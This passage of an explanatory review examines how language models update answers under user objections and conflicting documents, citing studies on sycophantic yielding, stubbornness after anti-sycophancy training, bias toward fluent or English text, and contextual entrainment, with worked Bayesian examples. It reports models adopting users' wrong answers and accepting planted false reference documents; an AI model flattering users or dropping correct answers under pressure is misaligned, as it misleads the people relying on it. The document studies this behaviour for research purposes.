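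Anonymity also made models more selective about changing their answers. For Qwen 2.5 32B on medical questions, it reduced the rate of switching from a right answer to a peer's wrong one by 64.3%, but the rate of correcting a wrong answer by only 14.9%. Kim and Khashabi similarly suggest that users who want to correct a model open a new session and ask it to evaluate the two answers.

A label saying who wrote an answer can affect how a model rates the answer without affecting whether the model corrects it. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) showed 40 model versions the same text, labelled as either their own or another model's. The versions rated it 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own. In a separate test, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels, but the errors may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

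### Yielding in current models

The models in Kim and Khashabi's study date from 2024 and early 2025. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off. On questions with a known answer, a scripted user pushed a wrong answer three times. The models ended up adopting it in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts and 29.7% of those about logic puzzles in which refuting the user required several clues.

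Models gave way mostly on puzzles they couldn't solve. They gave way 3.5% of the time on puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of the time on puzzles they almost never solved. At maximum reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only two models tested that way, never adopted the user's wrong answer on a reasoning problem. It may be reasonable for a model to accept a user's answer to a puzzle it can't solve, so many of the flips counted as sycophancy could be ordinary updating from a weak prior.

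Models sometimes give in to a user's wrong suggestion even when they seem certain. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked GPT-5.4 each question 50 times and then suggested a new, wrong option chosen at random. Across four sets of questions, the model switched in 5.5% to 16.6% of cases where all 50 answers had agreed, and in 16.3% to 29.9% of the other cases. Agreement between repeated answers doesn't guarantee that they are right, but a random suggestion is weak evidence that they are wrong.

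Yang and colleagues also report that the type of pressure made little difference. Plain repetition succeeded 15.0% of the time, compared with 12.9% when the user added a fallacious argument and 13.2% with an emotional appeal. Every version contained the same firm claim that the user was right, so the experiment varied what came before the claim but not how firmly the user made it. The result therefore may not conflict with the large effects of wording that Kim and Khashabi found.

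Two kinds of objection can affect the same model differently. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave eleven recent models moral dilemmas and compared each conversation with an identical one that lacked the user's objection. A user who stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently raised GPT-5 mini's rate of switching by 38.1 percentage points, while a user who only expressed doubt raised it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. Across ten of the models, the ranking for stated opinions was almost uncorrelated with the ranking for expressions of doubt (−0.01), so a single sycophancy score can be misleading.

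Apologies are also a poor guide to whether a model has revised its claim. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), models apologised or validated the user's view as often when they kept their claim as when they revised it.

Some of the newest models resist mistaken objections very well. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student presented a correct solution to an engineering statics problem and insisted that it was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work 98.5% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 92.5% of the time. Both did this more often than they solved the problems themselves (95.0% and 86.0%). The work was the student's, so attachment to a prior answer can't explain why the models resisted the objection.

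### Stubbornness

A model that never changed its answer would pass any test of resisting wrong alternatives, so Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested two kinds of message. One offered no evidence but pressed the model to give up a correct answer, and the other supplied a reference note to help it correct a wrong one. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to withstand pressure, its rate of yielding fell by 32.9 points on a set of fact-checking questions. But its rate of correcting errors from the evidence also fell, by 48.9 to 53.7 points, depending on whether the evidence came as a note or as the user's claim.

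Even before this training, all four models in the study gave evidence less weight when it came from a user. On average, the same text corrected fewer errors when it began "I think" than when the prompt called it a reference note. For Qwen3 8B, the correction rate fell from 53.7% to 40.0%. Users with good evidence can therefore be at a disadvantage, even though models often give in to users who have none.

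A model may also follow neither the user nor the evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used prompts in which the user asserted one answer and a passage supported another, and scored the passage's answer as correct. Qwen3.5-9B gave the passage's answer 44.0% of the time, the user's 22.5% of the time, and neither in the remaining third of cases.

An argument already in the conversation can make a model harder to correct. In a second experiment, Ni used questions that Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly only some of the time. When another participant stated the correct answer without giving reasons, the model corrected 80.2% of its errors if its earlier reasoning was left out of the prompt and 23.3% if it was included. Adding a true explanation to the stated answer raised the 23.3% to 71.4%. Including the earlier reasoning also helped the model keep correct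 answers, by about the same amount whether the prompt presented that reasoning as the model's own turn or as another participant's solution.

This differs from the latitude experiment, where the earlier answer lost its influence once the prompt attributed it to another model. That answer was a single letter, whereas Ni replayed a whole argument, which may persuade a model whoever wrote it. The argument "by another participant" was still the model's own text, so familiar wording could also have helped it keep its influence. Ni did not test an equally good argument for the same answer written by someone else.

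### Objections written by machines

Kim and Khashabi's experiment can't test the effect of familiar wording either, because the researchers never reworded a rebuttal to make it more or less predictable to the model under test. Other language models wrote the reasoning in the rebuttals, in much the same step-by-step format as the original answers, and the shortest objections came from templates. The judge and the model in conversation also read the same two arguments, so any advantage of familiar wording would largely cancel out when the adoption rates are compared.

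Machine-made objections may also occur in different situations than human ones. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared real users with Luna, a language model that plays the user. When an assistant disagreed with them, real users pushed back 19.3% of the time if the assistant was right and 23.8% if it was wrong. Luna pushed back 21.1% of the time if the assistant was right and 48.8% if it was wrong. Under the updating rule, a real user's objection would multiply the odds that the assistant's answer is right by 0.81 (19.3/23.8), and Luna's would multiply them by 0.43. An assistant that starts out 70% confident should therefore end at 65% after a real user's objection and at 50% after Luna's.

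Those figures depend on another model's judgement of who was right. When Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 150 of the disagreements, the rates were 14% and 27% for real users and 25% and 50% for Luna, so objections from the two were about equally informative. Luna differed more clearly from real users when the assistant agreed with the user. It often disputed the position it was supposed to hold, and in 20 such conversations it corrected its own claim 10 times, which no real user did.

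## Alternatives that are unfamiliar in content or in form

The experiments on disputes varied who objected and how firmly, but not how predictable the alternative was to the model. An alternative can be unfamiliar because its claim is improbable, or because it states a plausible claim in wording or a language that the model predicts poorly. Both kinds of unfamiliarity raise perplexity, but only the first is a reason to resist the alternative.

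### A rare but correct drug name

Suppose a user asks which drug US regulators have approved for Lambert-Eaton syndrome, a rare disorder that weakens the muscles. The model answers pyridostigmine, a common drug for a similar disorder. The user correctly replies that it's amifampridine.

When there are more than two possible answers, the updating rule applies to each of them. An answer's new probability is its initial probability times the chance that this user would say "amifampridine" if that answer were true, divided by the sum of these products for all the answers so that the results add up to 1. The numbers below are invented.

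| Answer | Before the objection | Chance of the user saying "amifampridine" | Product | After the objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyridostigmine | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.0225 | 0.33 |
| Amifampridine | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.58 |
| Any other drug | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.0060 | 0.09 |

The model should switch to amifampridine, even though it gave that answer only a 5% chance at first. Few people would come up with that name by mistake, so hearing it is strong evidence. If the user had said "aspirin", and the model had given aspirin a chance of 1 in 10,000, the same calculation would leave aspirin below 1%, and the model would be justified in resisting the claim.

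### Altered reference documents

Models tend to give improbable claims less weight. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, first without a reference document and then with one. They altered the answer in the document by varying amounts. For example, they multiplied doses by 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with variants that ranged from slight (Rob Greene for Bob Green) to comical (Blob Lawnface).

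One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for treating agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg.

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o was right to reject 300 mg, since a misprint is more likely than a maximum dose fifteen times its initial answer of 20 mg. Accepting 45 mg was factually wrong but perhaps reasonable, because neither 30 mg nor 45 mg is absurd given that starting point, and nothing in the document showed which was correct.

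Across the questions, models accepted the document's answer less often the further it was from the correct answer. Wu and colleagues describe this as distance from the model's own answer, but in the caption to their plots they define it as distance from the correct one. The two distances can differ a lot. For example, the 45 mg dose is 1.5 times the correct answer but 2.25 times GPT-4o's.

Models also accepted the document less often when they were more confident in their initial answer. The researchers measured confidence as the exponential of the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which equals one divided by the answer's perplexity. The slopes ranged from −0.10 to −0.45, so a model accepts the document 7 to 31.5 percentage points less often when its initial probability is 0.9 than when it is 0.2.

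Even so, GPT-4o followed the document in 60.8% of cases where its own answer was right and the document was wrong. That year's Claude Opus did so in 31.3%. Both models accepted about 90% of correct documents when their own answer was wrong, so Opus was better at telling correct documents from wrong ones, not just less likely to follow documents in general. These rates don't carry over to ordinary use, because ten of the eleven versions of the document were wrong for most of the questions, and the models had no information about this.

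### Newer models

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five newer models on 450 factual questions, grouped by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Each question came with one confident false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. When the sentence came just before the question, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.4% of the time. How well known the subject was made almost no difference in this case, but it did matter when the model had already answered the question in an earlier turn.

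| Model | Obscure subject, after answering | Well-known subject, after answering | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

All figures are rates of giving the false answer. The last column covers 100 of the questions, asked without an earlier answer in the conversation. Its results suggest that much of the acceptance had little to do with persuasion. GPT-5.5 usually repeated the sentence when it had no instructions to do otherwise, but rarely did so when prompted to answer from its own knowledge.

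The earlier answer may not be the only reason the models resisted more, because the prompt in that version also said "New source disagrees", which alerted them to a conflict. When a single message quoted GPT-5.5's answer back to it without this warning, the model still gave the false answer 98.2% of the time. A fair comparison would have used the warning in both versions.

Some of the false answers were also absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Models may therefore have resisted some false claims about well-known subjects because the claims were absurd, not because the models were sure of the right answer. When Jeripity Venkata excluded the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the false sentence even without an earlier answer, the link between fame and resistance was about half as strong for Llama, though still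 significant.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied the plausibility of passages that contradicted a model's answer. If a model's answer was that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party. The researchers told the models to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The plausible passages came from datasets in which a question can have several acceptable answers, so when GPT-5.2 changed its answer after reading one, it failed to follow the instruction, but the new answer wasn't necessarily false.

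### What the size of a disagreement can't reveal

A model that resists whatever lies far from its own answer will also resist good corrections, because its own answer may be the one that is far off. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, make this point with the updating rule in logarithms, with the odds for the document against the model:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log [ P(signal | document right) / P(signal | model right) ]

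A signal that is equally likely in both cases shouldn't change the odds, because the last term is then log 1, which is 0. The distance between two answers is the same whichever of them is wrong, so by itself it doesn't favour either.

They tested this on AdaCAD, a method that gives a document more weight the more the document shifts the model's predictions. On questions where the document was wrong, the shift in Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. In 267 cases where the model could answer correctly on its own and the document was wrong, the model gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 19.9% without it. The comparison of shifts covers only wrong documents, so it tests only part of the argument.

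A model can still be right to reject 300 mg of olanzapine, because other knowledge, such as the strength of olanzapine tablets, counts against that dose but not against 20 mg. Pham Van and Tran's system collects this kind of evidence by having the model write down its background knowledge. It also lets the operator specify how often documents are right. The system beat two other methods on the same model by 12 and 26 points on *ClashEval*'s questions.

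### The right answer in another language

Translation changes an answer's form while keeping its content. *Fairness or Fluency?* used 11,478 multiple-choice questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. A judge saw a question with a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language, along with an instruction to disregard the language. The researchers then swapped the languages and calculated

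preference for English = accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when it is in the other language

When the question was in English, the judges mostly favoured English answers. When the question was in the other language, the results depended on the judge. Aya-Expanse 32B almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus 14B almost always favoured the other language.

Suppose a judge choosing between an English answer and a Yoruba one is right 80% of the time when the English answer is correct and 60% when the Yoruba answer is. Its odds on the correct answer are 4 and 1.5. If the preference for English enters the updating rule as a factor that multiplies the odds in the first case and divides them in the second, that factor is the square root of 4/1.5, or 1.63. Without the preference, the judge would be right 71% of the time in both cases.

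The researchers then tested whether perplexity explains the preference by correlating the difference in log-perplexity between the two answers with the judge's preference, measured as the difference in log-probability between the two verdicts. The correlation was about −0.3 to −0.4. Judges therefore leaned towards the more predictable answer, as in the earlier studies of judges' votes, but the perplexity difference left 84% to 91% of the variation in preference unexplained. At the same perplexity difference, M-Prometheus also preferred an English answer more strongly when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English.

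This correlation mixes form with content. One answer in each pair is right, and a judge that knows the right answer may both find it more predictable and prefer it because it is right. The perplexity measure also left out most awkward phrasing, because GPT-4.1 first put each answer into the judge's usual style and the researchers then measured only the words that carried the answer. This makes it a fairer measure of the answer itself but a poor test of the effect of clumsy wording.

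For a more precise estimate, they fitted two formulas to the judges' preferences, one with perplexity alone and one that also included the language:

preference = a + b × log-perplexity difference + adjustment for the language

Adding the language improved the fit most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. The researchers used an F-test to check whether the improvement could be chance:

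F = [ (R² with language − R² without) / number of language terms ] / [ (1 − R² with language) / (comparisons − all terms) ]

R² is the share of variation that a formula explains. With many comparisons, even a small improvement in R² passes the F-test. If 14 language terms raised R² from 0.12 to 0.13 over 100,000 comparisons, F would be about 82, well above the 1.7 needed for significance. The size of the improvement is therefore more informative than its significance. The researchers also warn that noise in their perplexity figures may make perplexity look less important than it is, and language more important than it is.

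Poor comprehension may explain part of the result for Yoruba. Two of the judges did little better than chance when both answers were in Yoruba or both were in Swahili. But failing to understand an objection only justifies uncertainty about what it means, not more confidence in the model's own answer.

The language of the question matters too. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) reports that in 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, models cited the relevant document most accurately when it was in the language of the question and the others were in English. According to *Where's Waldo?* (2026), the language of the question made little difference to the answer when documents left gaps in knowledge, but much more when they conflicted. A dispute is such a conflict, so a user who objects to an answer using a source in another language may be at a disadvantage.

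### The same drug in clumsy and fluent wording

The user with the question about Lambert-Eaton syndrome might object in either of these ways:

- "nah its that amifampridine stuff they got for it"
- "The approved drug is amifampridine."

The same person makes the same claim in both wordings, so the model's confidence in amifampridine should be 0.58 either way. But suppose the clumsy wording halves the weight the model gives to amifampridine, from 0.040 to 0.020. Its confidence in amifampridine is then 0.41, below its 0.46 for pyridostigmine, so it keeps the wrong answer. Rewriting the objection fluently raises that confidence to 0.58, and the model switches to amifampridine.

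The 17-point difference between the two wordings is an error. The rise from 0.05 to 0.58 after the fluent objection is not an error, because the objection shows that someone who is often right named this drug. Staying near zero on aspirin would not be an error either, however well the user phrased the claim.

Wording can be legitimate evidence. A user who writes like a pharmacist, for example, may be more reliable on drugs. A misspelling can also change the claim by naming a different drug, such as "fampridine". To rule out these explanations, an experimenter could keep the drug's name intact and tell the model that an editor had reworded the same user's message.

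A rare name can cause errors even in a fluent sentence. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced familiar people and places in documents with fictitious ones, and models became worse at answering questions about them. But the models gave the original, real-world answer in only 1.0% to 3.2% of their failures on the reasoning questions. The unfamiliar names seem to have made the documents harder to reason about without often leading the models to answer from memory. In the drug example, a model would make more mistakes about amifampridine but would not necessarily choose pyridostigmine more often.

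### When a mention makes an answer more credible

An unfamiliar alternative may also become more likely just because it appears in the conversation. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that language models assign a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt. They call this effect contextual entrainment. If "Japan is in Asia" comes before a question about which continent Greece is on, "Asia" becomes more likely as the answer. Even a random word such as "Promotion" becomes more likely after it is mentioned. These words typically started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a mention could multiply them by 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

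If mentioning an answer raises its probability a hundredfold, an answer that started at 1 in 100,000 still reaches only 1 in 1,000. A mention alone therefore won't usually make a very improbable answer the most likely one. It matters more for an answer that was already fairly probable.

Whole sentences benefit too. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured the change in a sentence's average log-probability per token when the same sentence had already appeared in the prompt. In terms of perplexity, their measure is

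entrainment = log ( perplexity without the earlier mention / perplexity with it )

Sentences, including false ones, became more predictable once they appeared in the prompt, and the effect was smaller in larger models. A user's clumsy objection may therefore be hard to predict on first reading but easy for the model to repeat. The model's own earlier answer also becomes more predictable if it is visible. Losing this effect may partly explain why Gemma gave in so often when the latitude experiment hid its answer.

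A model can be likely to repeat a claim without judging it true. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) studied judgments of truth in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. They suspected that models are suggestible, meaning that a model becomes more confident in a claim because someone has presented it. For example, a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confidence that he was born in 1990.

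In one experiment, Qwen3 8B generated ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, then judged in separate prompts whether each one was correct. Its confidence in a candidate was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The confidences for each question were then added up, with overlapping candidates discounted. At most one rival answer can be true, so the total shouldn't exceed 1, but it often did. The total was higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly, as expected if models are more suggestible about things they don't know. On many of those questions, however, the total was close to 0, so the model's confidence did sometimes reflect its lack of knowledge.

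Their correction divides the confidence in an answer by the total whenever the total exceeds 100%. The two birth years would each go from 60% to 50%. For GPT-4.1 on a set of difficult factual questions, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.547 to 0.164. Lowering confidence would shrink that gap for any overconfident model, but the correction also raised the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, from 64% to 73%.

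These results show that the model's judgments were inconsistent, but not that mentioning the answers caused the inconsistency. The researchers had no measure of the model's confidence in an unmentioned answer. They also cite a different explanation, in which a reasoner pulls every probability towards the same starting value. Ten candidates at 15% each would add up to 150% even if mentioning them had no effect.

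Wang and Stengel-Eskin add that suggestibility may not be strictly irrational, because people often mention an answer for a reason. This applies to a user who objects, but in their experiment a program presented every candidate in turn, so being asked about an answer was no evidence that it was correct. Repetition isn't evidence either, but it still affects models' answers. When Sun and colleagues repeated a passage several times, models made fewer errors overall, but the remaining errors disproportionately favoured the answer that appeared more often.

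For the drug question, an alphabetical list of every drug that neurologists prescribe would be the purest test of whether a mention alone changes the model's confidence. Amifampridine would be on the list whether or not it was the right answer, so the model's confidence in it should stay at 0.05. If the list doubles the weight the model gives to amifampridine, the model's confidence in it rises to about 0.10, which is an error even though amifampridine is correct. The same doubling could hide a bias against clumsy wording. If the mention doubles the weight of the user's answer and the wording halves it, the two errors cancel and the model's confidence is the correct 0.58.
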